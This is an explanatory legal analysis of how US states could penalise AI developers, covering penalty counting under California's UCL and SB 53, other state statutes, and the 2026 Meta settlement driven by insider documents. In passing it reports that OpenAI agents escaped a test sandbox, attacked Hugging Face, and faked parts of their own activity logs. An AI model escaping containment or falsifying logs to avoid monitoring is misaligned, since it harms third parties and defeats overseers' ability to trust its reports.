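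OpenAI's best defense may be that it did not deceive anyone. Courts often find that no reasonable customer would rely on vague boasts such as "safety is core to our mission." OpenAI has also published many of its products' faults. Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to prove that the company knew ChatGPT could advise people on committing crimes, but OpenAI can cite the same report to argue that it disclosed the risk. Florida can answer that parents see advertisements and do not read technical reports.

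An insider could make the most difference here. If OpenAI told customers that it monitored every test, and an employee has a record of managers continuing a test after the monitor failed, the company can no longer call its promise a vague boast.

OpenAI may also argue that the people who came to harm were already in crisis, and that it has since improved its product. The first argument matters most for damages, since many consumer protection statutes let an AG seek penalties for a deceptive statement without proving that it injured a particular person. The improvements could persuade a judge that some of the orders are no longer necessary, and Fortune notes that all the allegations in the October suits might predate ChatGPT for Teens. But Common Sense Media, a child safety group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Improvements also do not erase penalties for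 earlier conduct.

State courts have not yet settled most of these questions. Bernard and Hendrix wrote in mid-October that the claims by Florida and the eight other states were still awaiting consideration, and California's suit was less than three weeks old in early December.

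## Penalties under California's cap and under other state laws

If a state wins its case against OpenAI, a judge will decide how much the company owes, and the amount will depend heavily on what the judge counts as a single violation. A law with a $2,500 penalty can cost a company far more than one with a $1 million penalty if the judge counts enough violations.

### The basic calculation

The most a court can impose under one of these laws is:

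**maximum penalty = rate per violation × number of violations × number of defendants**

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. There will usually be only one defendant, because the penalty falls on the developer that trained the model and not on each of its affiliates.

The rate under California's UCL is much lower. In its November suit, California asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua. Two OpenAI entities are defendants, so each violation could cost $5,000, and 200 violations would match one maximum SB 53 penalty. The suit also names 100 unidentified defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later.

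Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation from five OpenAI entities and Altman, PPC Land reported. Florida's statute allows these penalties only for willful violations, where the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. If the court held all six defendants liable, each violation could cost $60,000.

| Law | Maximum per violation, per defendant | Defendants | Violations needed to reach $1 million |
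|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| UCL | $2,500 | 1 | 400 |
| UCL, as in California's suit | $2,500 | 2 | 200 |
| Florida's statute | $10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Florida's statute, as in Florida's suit | $10,000 | 6 | 17 |

To multiply the penalty by naming more defendants, a state has to show that each one took part in the violation or was legally responsible for it. OpenAI's nonprofit arm could argue that it did not run the tests, and Altman could argue that he did not write the advertisements.

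### How courts count violations

The UCL does not define what counts as a single violation, so California judges choose a unit that fits the case. The state's Supreme Court set the starting point in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales. It counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers made false statements, regardless of how many false statements they made to that person.

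That rule is harder to apply to a public advertisement, because nobody knows exactly who read it. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), a California appeals court counted at least one violation for publishing a newspaper advertisement, plus one for each person who read it or responded to it. It declined to treat every copy of the newspaper as a violation. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a case about misleading price comparisons on a shopping website, the trial judge counted violations by day. The appeals court upheld the resulting penalty of about $6.8 million.

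The leading recent case is *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each deceptive marketing communication, half the maximum of $2,500 under both the UCL and the state's False Advertising Law. The penalties under the two laws totaled about $344 million. An appeals court cut this to $302 million because the state lacked evidence of what salespeople had told doctors in conversation.

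California's award was 302 times the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation, even though the laws it was based on allow only a four-hundredth as much per violation. California went to trial without a coalition. A group of 41 states and Washington, D.C. had settled similar claims with the company for a total of about $117 million.

Johnson & Johnson had sent out a very large number of brochures and other materials. A case about AI testing may involve far fewer acts that could be counted as violations. If a judge treated 80 of the losses of control that OpenAI admitted as violations by both defendants in California's suit, the maximum would be $400,000, less than a single SB 53 penalty. If the judge instead counted each of the roughly 17,000 "attacker actions" that Hugging Face recorded, the maximum would be about $85 million. California would have trouble defending the larger count, because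 the actions were steps in one attack and OpenAI could argue that it made only one decision to run the test.

The state could count more violations by focusing on what OpenAI told its customers. Under *Jayhill*, each customer who received a false assurance could count as a separate violation, though it would be difficult to prove who received it.

Like the UCL, SB 53 does not define a violation, so it is unclear how violations should be counted. If a company makes the same false claim in its safety framework, a blog post and a model's transparency report, California could argue that it made three false statements and owes up to $3 million. The company could reply that it told one falsehood. The act caps the penalty for each violation but not the total, so a company that repeatedly broke its framework could face many penalties. California would still find it hard to multiply violations by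 the number of users, because the act's duties concern documents, incidents and statements, not individual customers.

### What holds totals down

Judges rarely award the maximum. The UCL requires them to consider the seriousness of the misconduct, the number of violations, how long the misconduct lasted, whether it was willful, and the defendant's wealth. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that a company has no right to a jury in a UCL penalty case brought by the government. A single judge therefore decides the case, and can find thousands of violations but set the penalty at a few dollars for each.

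The state also has to prove the violations it wants the judge to count. An engineer inside the company may be able to prove that it skipped a safety test, but will seldom know how many people in Ohio read the company's claim that it had done the test. The AG would need sales records and website statistics to show that, and might have to subpoena them.

The US and California constitutions both forbid excessive fines. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), the California Supreme Court listed four considerations: how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty compared with the harm, what penalties similar laws impose, and whether the defendant could pay. A company the size of OpenAI would gain little by arguing that it could not pay. It could make a stronger argument that SB 53 is a similar law and that the same conduct should not carry a penalty hundreds of times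 larger than SB 53 allows.

This limit matters most when an AG counts every user. If an AI company had ten million users in California and each was a separate violation, the UCL maximum would be $25 billion. No judge is likely to impose that for one misleading sentence on a website, and the company's lawyers will know it. The figure may still strengthen the AG's opening position in settlement talks.

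### Whether the cap limits California's other claims

The text of SB 53 does not limit California to obtaining $1 million per violation, a limit that would give the state a strong reason to want help from other states. According to the California Legislature, the act's duties are cumulative with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The provision that only the AG can sue applies to "a civil penalty described in this section", not to penalties described elsewhere.

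The UCL's remedies likewise add to those in the state's other laws unless the legislature expressly provides otherwise, and SB 53 contains no such exclusion. California could therefore sue under both laws over the same false statement, seeking the SB 53 penalty, UCL penalties and a court order.

The UCL can also turn a breach of SB 53 into a separate violation. The UCL covers any "unlawful" business practice, and the California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that it "borrows" violations of other laws. California has already combined laws in this way in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025) against the streaming service Sling TV, which cites both the state's consumer privacy act and the UCL.

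California has the better argument that it can add UCL penalties for a breach of SB 53, although the state's courts do not appear to have decided the question. A developer could seriously argue that if the state could add thousands of UCL penalties for the same breach, the legislature's late compromise on a lower maximum would mean very little. *Cel-Tech* also held that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. But limiting the penalty for a false safety claim does not permit the claim, and the legislature could have excluded the UCL in a sentence if it had wanted to.

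Borrowing would be most useful where SB 53 imposes a duty but no penalty:

- **Smaller developers.** A UCL claim could reach a frontier developer that made false statements about catastrophic risk but was too small for SB 53's penalty.
- **Retaliation.** An AG could argue that retaliation against a covered employee is an unlawful business practice and seek a penalty and a court order, so the employee would not have to fight the company alone.

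The AG may not need SB 53. The UCL also prohibits "fraudulent" practices, meaning those likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove intent to deceive. This could help the AG when a developer relies on SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, because that exception applies only to SB 53's own ban on false statements. A judge might still reduce the UCL penalty for an honest mistake.

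California's November suit follows this general approach. The state listed the more specific law in the Sling TV caption but did not list SB 53 in the OpenAI caption, which suggests that it is not seeking that act's own penalty. It may still be using SB 53 as one of the laws behind its UCL claim. The allegations about misleading assurances and broken internal policies would fit, because SB 53 penalizes similar conduct when the false statement concerns catastrophic risk or the broken policy is part of the published framework.

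Besides the AG, district attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities, including San Francisco, can sue for UCL penalties. SB 53 overrides recent local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but the UCL is a state law, even when a city attorney enforces it. If California's AG did nothing with an insider's report, a local prosecutor who learned of the problem could still bring a case.

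Private groups can also sue under the UCL, but they cannot collect civil penalties and must show that they lost money or property. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies have no reliable way to control their AI systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not money. One of the lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's AG when the state helped lead the December 2025 letter to AI companies.

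### Enforcement of SB 53 so far

California does not appear to have brought a penalty case under SB 53 in the act's first eleven months. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a watchdog's accusation in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the act, but no public case followed.

The Hugging Face attack, which California considered below the reporting threshold, was the first big test of SB 53. At a legislative hearing about it on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

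The act excludes evaluations for only one type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made the act sound narrower than it is by reporting that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company.

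So California could argue that OpenAI should have reported the attack. Later in August, the evaluation group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. California could argue that the agents were deceiving OpenAI to avoid its monitoring, but it would also have to show that their behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and came nowhere near causing a catastrophe. Even if California won, the penalty for one failure to report would be at most $1 million.

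An employee could help the state more by showing that a company had not followed its own framework. If the company promised in its framework that staff would review every high-risk test, and an employee has records of 20 tests that nobody reviewed, California could argue for 20 violations and a maximum penalty of $20 million. The company would argue that it committed only one violation.

The stronger law OpenAI requested in August would widen the reporting duty. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, including conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That change would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the reported proposal did not include a higher penalty. California's 2026 lawmaking season ended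 with the governor's September 30 deadline for signing bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so further changes will have to wait for the next session.

In November, the governor's office published more ambitious recommendations. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and allow officials to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are still only proposals, but if legislators adopt them, the power to shut down a dangerous model would give California far more leverage than a larger fine.

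### New York's RAISE Act

As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lets the state's AG seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for false statements and failures to report. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, respectively. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

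New York's higher maximum penalty for repeat violations is an improvement on SB 53, which sets the same maximum for every violation. From January 2027, a false statement about catastrophic risk could violate both laws and cost a first-time violator up to $2 million. An employee who reports something that happened in 2026 cannot rely on New York's penalty, because the act was not in force then.

The Next Web reported that the New York and Illinois laws both have stronger requirements than SB 53 and that OpenAI supported them. An AG can find more breaches under stronger requirements, but adding more states with similar caps would not add much financial pressure. If all 50 states capped the penalty at $1 million, a false statement that violated every law once would cost at most $50 million, or about nine hours of sales for the hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue.

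### What one false statement could cost

Suppose a large developer tells customers on its website that people monitored every cybersecurity test of a new model. The statement stays up for 30 days. An employee then gives California's AG records showing that nobody monitored the tests for one week.

The calculation below assumes that the company is the only defendant and that ten states take action under their consumer protection statutes. California's rate is $2,500 and Florida's is $10,000. For simplicity, the calculation uses $5,000, the rate in New York and Massachusetts, for each of the other eight. In the high version, California proves that 20,000 customers read the statement before buying, Florida proves 10,000, and each of the other eight proves 5,000. These customer numbers are invented.

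| | Low: one violation per state | Middle: one violation per day | High: one violation per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL alone | $2,500 | $75,000 | $50 million |
| Ten states' consumer statutes | $52,500 | $1,575,000 | $350 million |

For comparison, SB 53 alone would allow a penalty of up to $1 million for the one false statement, regardless of how many days it was online or how many customers read it.

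In the low version, the ten states together could get about a twentieth of what California could seek under SB 53, so the coalition would add almost nothing financially. If each day counts as a violation, the ten states together could just exceed the SB 53 maximum. If each customer counts as a violation, California alone could exceed that maximum fifty times over, and adding the other nine states would multiply California's total by seven.

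The method of counting violations therefore affects the maximum penalty more than the number of states does. Counting one violation per customer instead of a single violation multiplies California's maximum by 20,000, while adding nine states multiplies it by between seven and 21. An attorney general with a good insider report may gain more from finding out who relied on a false claim than from recruiting another state.

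The high total of $350 million is a maximum, equal to about two and a half days of sales for the developer with $50 billion in revenue. If judges awarded a tenth of it, the company would owe $35 million, or about six hours of sales. The company could afford either amount, though it might still settle to avoid ten trials and the resulting publicity.

The high version also assumes facts that may not be true. Few people read an AI company's safety pages before subscribing, and those who do may not care how it monitors cybersecurity tests. The states would have a much easier case if the company had made the monitoring claim in its advertisements or in contracts with business customers, because the company would have records of who received them.

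Other states could help most with proof. Once California had the company's test logs, each state could use them, where sharing was allowed, to show that the claim was false. Each would still need to prove its own violations, because California cannot collect penalties for customers in other states, such as Florida. That limit is the clearest financial reason for a coalition, even though California's laws may let it recover penalties well beyond its $1 million cap.

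### If federal law displaces state AI rules

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law displacing state AI rules, although the Trump administration had been trying to stop states from acting alone and OpenAI hoped for national legislation in early 2027. Such a law would most threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they specifically regulate frontier developers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a UCL claim that borrowed a breach of SB 53 would probably fail with it. A claim that a company deceived its customers has a better chance of surviving because it relies on a law that applies to every business. The ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, and the Senate later removed, made an exception for many general laws of this kind. Congress could still write a broader ban that covered any state claim about AI safety.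 A court ruling could have a narrower effect than a federal ban. xAI has challenged another California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data, as an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If courts accepted a similar argument against SB 53, they might strike down its publication duties, but states could still seek penalties under their consumer laws for false claims that a company made voluntarily.

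## Insiders' documents and the Meta settlement of 2026

The case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the closest precedent for an insider's evidence leading to joint action by many states. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021, and state attorneys general announced a joint investigation that November. They sued in 2023 and went to trial in August 2026. Eight days after the trial opened, Meta agreed to pay the states at least $12.19 billion and to restrict how teenagers use its apps.

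### The documents and the states that received them

Haugen gave documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and to The Wall Street Journal. Some of the most damaging were slides about Instagram's effect on teenage girls. One read, "We make body issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", according to Context's *How leaked Facebook documents propelled social media lawsuits*. In another document, a researcher estimated that 70% of reported cases of adults exploiting minors on the platform could be traced to "People You May Know", which recommends friends.

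Facebook, as Meta was then called, replied that critics had taken the documents out of context. It said the slide about body image applied only to girls who had already reported problems, and it published an annotated version. An outsider cannot easily judge such a reply without the underlying research, which an AG can subpoena.

John Tye, who represented Haugen through the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, said the legal team had given some of the SEC documents to the AG offices of California, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Vermont, according to GigaLaw's *Lawyers for Facebook Whistleblower Share Documents with State Officials* (2021). The lawyers hoped the states could help impose limits on the company. Nebraska and Tennessee had Republican AGs at the time and the other three states had Democrats, so the documents reached both parties from the start.

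All five states later helped lead the multistate investigation. The other three leaders were Florida, Kentucky and New Jersey, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Haugen's lawyers may have chosen offices that were already interested, so the overlap does not prove that the documents persuaded the five to lead. But an office that already has evidence has more reason to commit its staff.

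Ohio was not on Tye's list, but it sued quickly. On November 15, 2021, its AG accused Facebook of securities fraud, alleging that the company had misled the public about its algorithm in order to boost its share price (Schweller, 2021, *Ohio AG Sues Facebook for Securities Fraud Following Whistleblower Allegations*). An AI developer that sells shares to the public could face a similar claim if an insider shows that it misled investors about safety.

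### From the investigation to the trial

The attorneys general investigated Meta for almost two years before 42 of them sued on October 24, 2023. Thirty-three states filed a joint federal complaint in California, seven states and Washington, D.C. sued in their local courts, and Florida filed a separate federal suit, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The states that led the investigation were not committed to suing together, and four of the eight (Florida, Massachusetts, Tennessee and Vermont) did not join the joint complaint.

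The federal complaint combined the states' consumer protection laws with COPPA, the children's privacy law. Meta tried to have the case dismissed under Section 230, the liability shield for online services. The Ninth Circuit ruled that it could not yet hear Meta's appeal on this point, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether Section 230 protected Meta.

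In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial. She found that a jury needed to decide whether Meta had deceived the public, designed its platforms in harmful ways and known about users under 13. She also ruled that if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements for parental notice and consent, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

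The trial opened in Oakland on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented claims under their own laws, while all 29 states still in the federal suit pursued the COPPA claim. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a report that the four lead states sought roughly $200 billion in penalties. Meta calculated that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that figure unlikely or even impossible, according to Ortutay and Chan.

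Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying late on August 25. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that the states had accused him of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that reminds teenagers to close the app, although very few of them used it. Meta and the states filed their settlement the next morning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been due to testify but never did.

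### What came from insiders and what came from Meta

Haugen's documents showed the states that Meta had studied its effects on teenagers, and included some of the results. Former employees, including whistleblowers who took documents from Meta, were "crucial" to the AGs' cases, according to Hughes (2026) in *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases*. By contrast, EPIC, a privacy group that supported the states in court, emphasized that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages they had obtained through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit must give evidence to the other.

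The states probably had much of this evidence before they sued. New Hampshire blacked out significant portions of its complaint when it filed in October 2023. Five weeks later it released the full text and said the blacked-out passages drew on Meta's own documents (New Hampshire Department of Justice (2023)). Haugen's best-known slides had been public for two years, so the state had little reason to hide them. The passages more likely drew on material that Meta had given the states in confidence during the investigation.

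Discovery added details about who made decisions. The New York Times' *How Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta Failed Children on Safety* reports that Tennessee filed about 1,400 pages of company documents and correspondence as evidence. In one exchange, Susan Li, who later became Meta's chief financial officer, told a colleague that a project was "not funded" because of staffing constraints. Mosseri later declined to fund it too. When research slides show that employees knew about a problem, emails like these can show which executives decided not to spend money on it.

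The lawsuits also made more documents public. After a court unsealed some in November 2025, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, argued that they showed Meta had lied to the Senate about whether it could tell if its platforms were linked to anxiety and depression. Meta disputed the states' claims throughout the case.

Former employees were witnesses as well as sources of documents. Arturo Béjar, once an engineering director at Meta, testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023. *Warren, Senators Request Documents from Mark Zuckerberg* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that court material Massachusetts unsealed that November supported his testimony. In August 2026 Béjar told the Oakland jury that Meta had consistently put profits before safety. A witness can explain an ambiguous email, and the email makes it harder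 to dismiss the witness as a disgruntled former employee.

Many people whose warnings appeared in the case never became whistleblowers. The unsealed federal complaint led Bob Ferguson, then Washington's attorney general, to accuse Meta's leaders of ignoring "repeated warnings from their employees and researchers" (Washington State Attorney General's Office). The states could use those warnings because employees had written them down and Meta had to hand them over.

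### Whether the states would have sued without Haugen

The AGs were worried about Instagram before Haugen came forward. In May 2021, 44 of them urged Facebook to abandon its planned version for children, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). States have also sued other social media companies without a leak as large as Haugen's, although they may have learned from the Meta investigation how to build such a case. The COPPA claim did not depend on the best-known slides, because those concerned teenagers' mental health rather than the data of children under 13.

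On the other hand, the AGs had only written a letter in May. They opened an investigation within about two months of the first newspaper stories based on Haugen's documents, and Ortutay and Chan trace the investigation to those stories. Dozens of families and school districts also relied on the documents to argue that Meta knew about the harm, and lawyers and researchers told Context that the documents were a "game-changer".

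Some states would probably have sued Meta eventually, but without Haugen they would have started later and known less about which documents to request. Her material only had to convince attorneys general that Meta's files were worth several years of work, not win the case itself.

An AI employee may have a harder task than Haugen, who warned about a popular app and a harm that many parents already suspected. A report that a company skipped testing its model for biological weapons risks would need far more explanation.

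### What Meta agreed to

The main settlement covers 47 states, Washington, D.C. and three territories. Meta must pay them $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total could rise to $17.1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Texas negotiated a separate deal worth about $1 billion, so Meta describes the total as $18 billion. New Jersey's attorney general called the main settlement the largest in a state consumer protection case apart from the 1990s tobacco deals, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

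Meta also has to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18. The main changes, as described in California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), are:

- a daily limit of two hours, which only a parent can lift
- a block on using the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., which also only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
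- hidden "like" counts and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content

The two-hour limit applies to both apps combined, but the time limits and night block do not cover direct messages (Meta (2026)). Meta must also stop making false or misleading statements about its safety features. A similar ban would be useful in an AI settlement because a developer that later exaggerated its testing would violate a court order as well as consumer law.

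The extra $4.9 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok both adopting a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and making payments of their own. Meta says each must match the whole conditional amount, while Ortutay and Chan reported that the two could split it. If YouTube and TikTok agree, Meta's own limits will also become stricter. Meta argues, reasonably, that restricting one app just sends teenagers to another, but it also benefits if its competitors face the same restrictions.

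OpenAI has made a similar argument, responding to the October lawsuits by asking for industry-wide rules. If it offered a settlement in which some of the money depended on Anthropic or Google doing the same, AGs should not count on receiving that part.

Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement brought changes earlier and with more certainty than continuing the trial would have, but the public lost any findings the trial might have produced about what Meta's leaders knew.

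### How the court approved it

Before entering a consent judgment, a judge asks whether it is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The judge need not decide whether the judgment is the best deal the states could have won, and generally presumes it is valid if both sides negotiated at arm's length.

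At a hearing on August 26, Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the deal but had doubts about parts of it. She asked how teenagers might get around the parental controls, what would happen to those whose parents would not or could not supervise them, and whether YouTube and TikTok would ever trigger the conditional payments. The lawyers answered that states were already suing those companies or considering laws with similar requirements. She said she would not prolong such a complicated case "for a tweak", and entered the judgment later that day, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

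Meta has six months from the judge's quick approval to make the changes to its apps, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The deadline is therefore about the end of February 2027. There is little evidence yet on whether the new limits work.

Several critics think the states accepted too little. Béjar called the settlement a "significant milestone" but objected that it lets Meta define harm (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*). EPIC argued that much of the settlement requires Meta to deliver protections it already claimed to offer, and that Meta can keep using people's behavior to hold their attention. Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalized, but will not get one by default. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that checking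 ages could invade every user's privacy (States Newsroom, 2026, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*).

### Who negotiated and how the states divided the money

Settlement talks lasted more than two years and involved technical experts as well as lawyers, according to the Oregon Department of Justice. The talks must therefore have begun within about ten months of the 2023 suits, while both sides were still preparing for trial. They ended only after jurors had begun hearing witnesses. The prospect of a verdict and New Mexico's victory over Meta earlier that month probably helped bring about the settlement.

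States could join the settlement without having stayed in the federal case. Georgia, Michigan, Missouri and North Dakota were among the original 33 plaintiffs but not among the 29 that asked the court to approve the settlement. All four still joined it, as did states that had sued in their own courts. A deal with nearly every state is worth more to Meta because it removes most of the remaining cases at once.

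Florida had helped lead the investigation, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, rejected the deal and called the payments "peanuts compared to the profound harms" to children. Meta promised the new settings only in participating states and territories, so Florida's teenagers may not get them.

The states will receive their money in annual installments. States Newsroom reported that they divided it by population, but the announced amounts do not fit that exactly. New Jersey expects at least $525 million and Virginia's share is $353 million, although New Jersey has only slightly more people. New Jersey's share may be larger because it helped lead both the investigation and the trial, but California did too and will receive less per resident.

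California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion from the settlement, which earmarks a significant part of that for preventing or treating harm to young people from social media, but the state's legislature and governor will decide how to spend it. Money from an AI settlement could likewise be spent on something other than the harm that led to it. If AGs wanted to pay for outside testing of dangerous models, for example, they would have to write that into the agreement and might still need legislators to approve the spending.

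### Who checks that Meta complies

An independent auditor will test whether Meta keeps its promises and report to a bipartisan committee of AGs. Summaries of its findings will be public. The auditor can inspect Meta's data, systems and records and speak to its staff, according to JURIST. It can also raise concerns with the AGs directly.

The committee has six AGs. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that some Meta whistleblowers see the auditor as a key part of the deal. The audit requirement is the term with the clearest lesson for AI. California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, but a coalition persuaded Meta to accept them in a settlement. An auditor with similar access to an AI developer could check whether monitoring had worked during a dangerous test without relying on the company's published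 account.

The auditor cannot see privileged material, and the judge had raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The audits will also last only five years, while most of Meta's obligations last ten. The daily time limit and night block will also end after five years unless YouTube and TikTok join. After the audits end, AGs will have to rely on their own investigations, complaints from the public and, again, insiders. If Meta breaks the agreement, the participating governments can ask a court to enforce it. Affected families cannot sue under the agreement, but they and school districts can still bring their own claims about the underlying harm.

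### New Mexico's larger award

New Mexico sued Meta on its own in state court and won before the Oakland trial began. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection laws. In August, according to Insurance Journal, a Santa Fe judge compared Meta to a polluting factory, ordered it to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm to young people, and required time limits and fewer notifications. The comparison may interest California, which has brought a public nuisance claim against OpenAI, because pollution is a classic example of a public nuisance.

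New Mexico's award is far larger for its population than any announced share of the settlement. The table divides each amount by a rounded estimate of the state's population:

| State | How it acted | Amount | Amount per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | Won at trial alone | $942 million | About $450 |
| New Jersey | Helped lead the federal trial | At least $525 million | About $55 |
| Massachusetts | Sued in its own courts, then joined the settlement | At least $366 million | About $52 |
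| Virginia | Joined the federal suit | $353 million | About $40 |
| California | Helped lead the federal trial | At least $1.5 billion | About $38 |
| Texas | Settled separately | About $1 billion | About $32 |

If the 47 states had each won as much per resident as New Mexico did, Meta would owe well over $100 billion. But Meta would fight a judgment of that size much harder than one for the $942 million it might pay New Mexico, and some of the 47 states could have lost at trial. New Mexico's money is less certain because Meta can appeal the judgment, whereas it has agreed to the settlement, though the settling states must wait ten years to receive the full amount.

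Texas also acted alone, but it settled, and it received no more per resident than California's guaranteed minimum. This suggests that New Mexico gained by going to trial, not simply by staying out of the coalition.

Swift reported that the coalition obtained enforcement terms, including the auditor, that New Mexico could not get from Meta in its court order. The coalition also secured changes across most of the country, which no single state court was likely to order. For an insider who wants a company to change how it operates, these results may matter more than a larger payment to one state.

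### The money and the timetable beside an AI warning

The guaranteed $12.19 billion equals 12,190 maximum penalties under SB 53, and even New Mexico's $375 million jury award equals 375. On money alone, SB 53 could match the leverage that consumer protection law gave the states only if a developer violated SB 53 thousands of times.

Those sums depended on Meta's millions of young users, and a case about AI testing may offer far fewer violations to count.

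The payments are also manageable for Meta, averaging about $1.2 billion a year, a little over two days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day it announced the settlement, so investors may have expected something worse. The required changes to its apps could cost Meta more than the payments if teenagers spend less time on them.

Speed is the greater problem, since almost five years passed between Haugen's disclosures and the settlement. If an employee of an AI company reported a danger in December 2026 and the case moved at the same pace, the company would settle in late 2031. Social media harms build up over years, so even late protections can help the next group of teenagers, but a settlement in 2031 could not undo a catastrophic cyberattack in 2027.

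Companies sometimes change sooner. Facebook stopped recommending children's accounts to adults after Haugen's documents became public, and Meta introduced teen accounts with more protections in 2024, the year after the states sued. It is hard to know how much of this the AGs caused. Haugen noted that many of the safety features Meta promotes appeared around the time Britain introduced design rules for children's online services, according to the Baker City Herald's *Facebook whistleblower praises Meta’s recent troubles as a ‘historic day’*.

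AGs have moved faster against OpenAI, which California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. But a lawsuit alone does not force a company to change a practice while the case is pending. For that, an AG would normally have to ask the court for a preliminary injunction. The judge would expect convincing evidence within weeks, before the normal exchange of documents had produced much. An employee who already has the test logs, or can say exactly where they are, would be most valuable then.

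## Coalitions and single states in earlier technology and privacy cases

Meta settled with a large coalition of states in 2026, but the states also had insiders' documents and a jury was already hearing witnesses, so the coalition's size may not be why Meta settled. Older privacy cases are a better test of whether coalition size matters. In one, Google settled with 40 states together and with several others separately over the same conduct.

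### Five coalition settlements

Two of the older cases concerned Google. Its Street View cars, which photographed roads for its maps, also recorded data from unsecured wireless networks between 2008 and March 2010. The data may have included complete emails, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Announces $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Google*. In the other case, Apple's Safari browser blocked other companies' tracking files (cookies) by default, but Google got around this setting and placed them for about eight months in 2011 and 2012, according to the Ohio Attorney General's Office in *Ohio to Receive $716,624 in Google Multistate Settlement* (2013).

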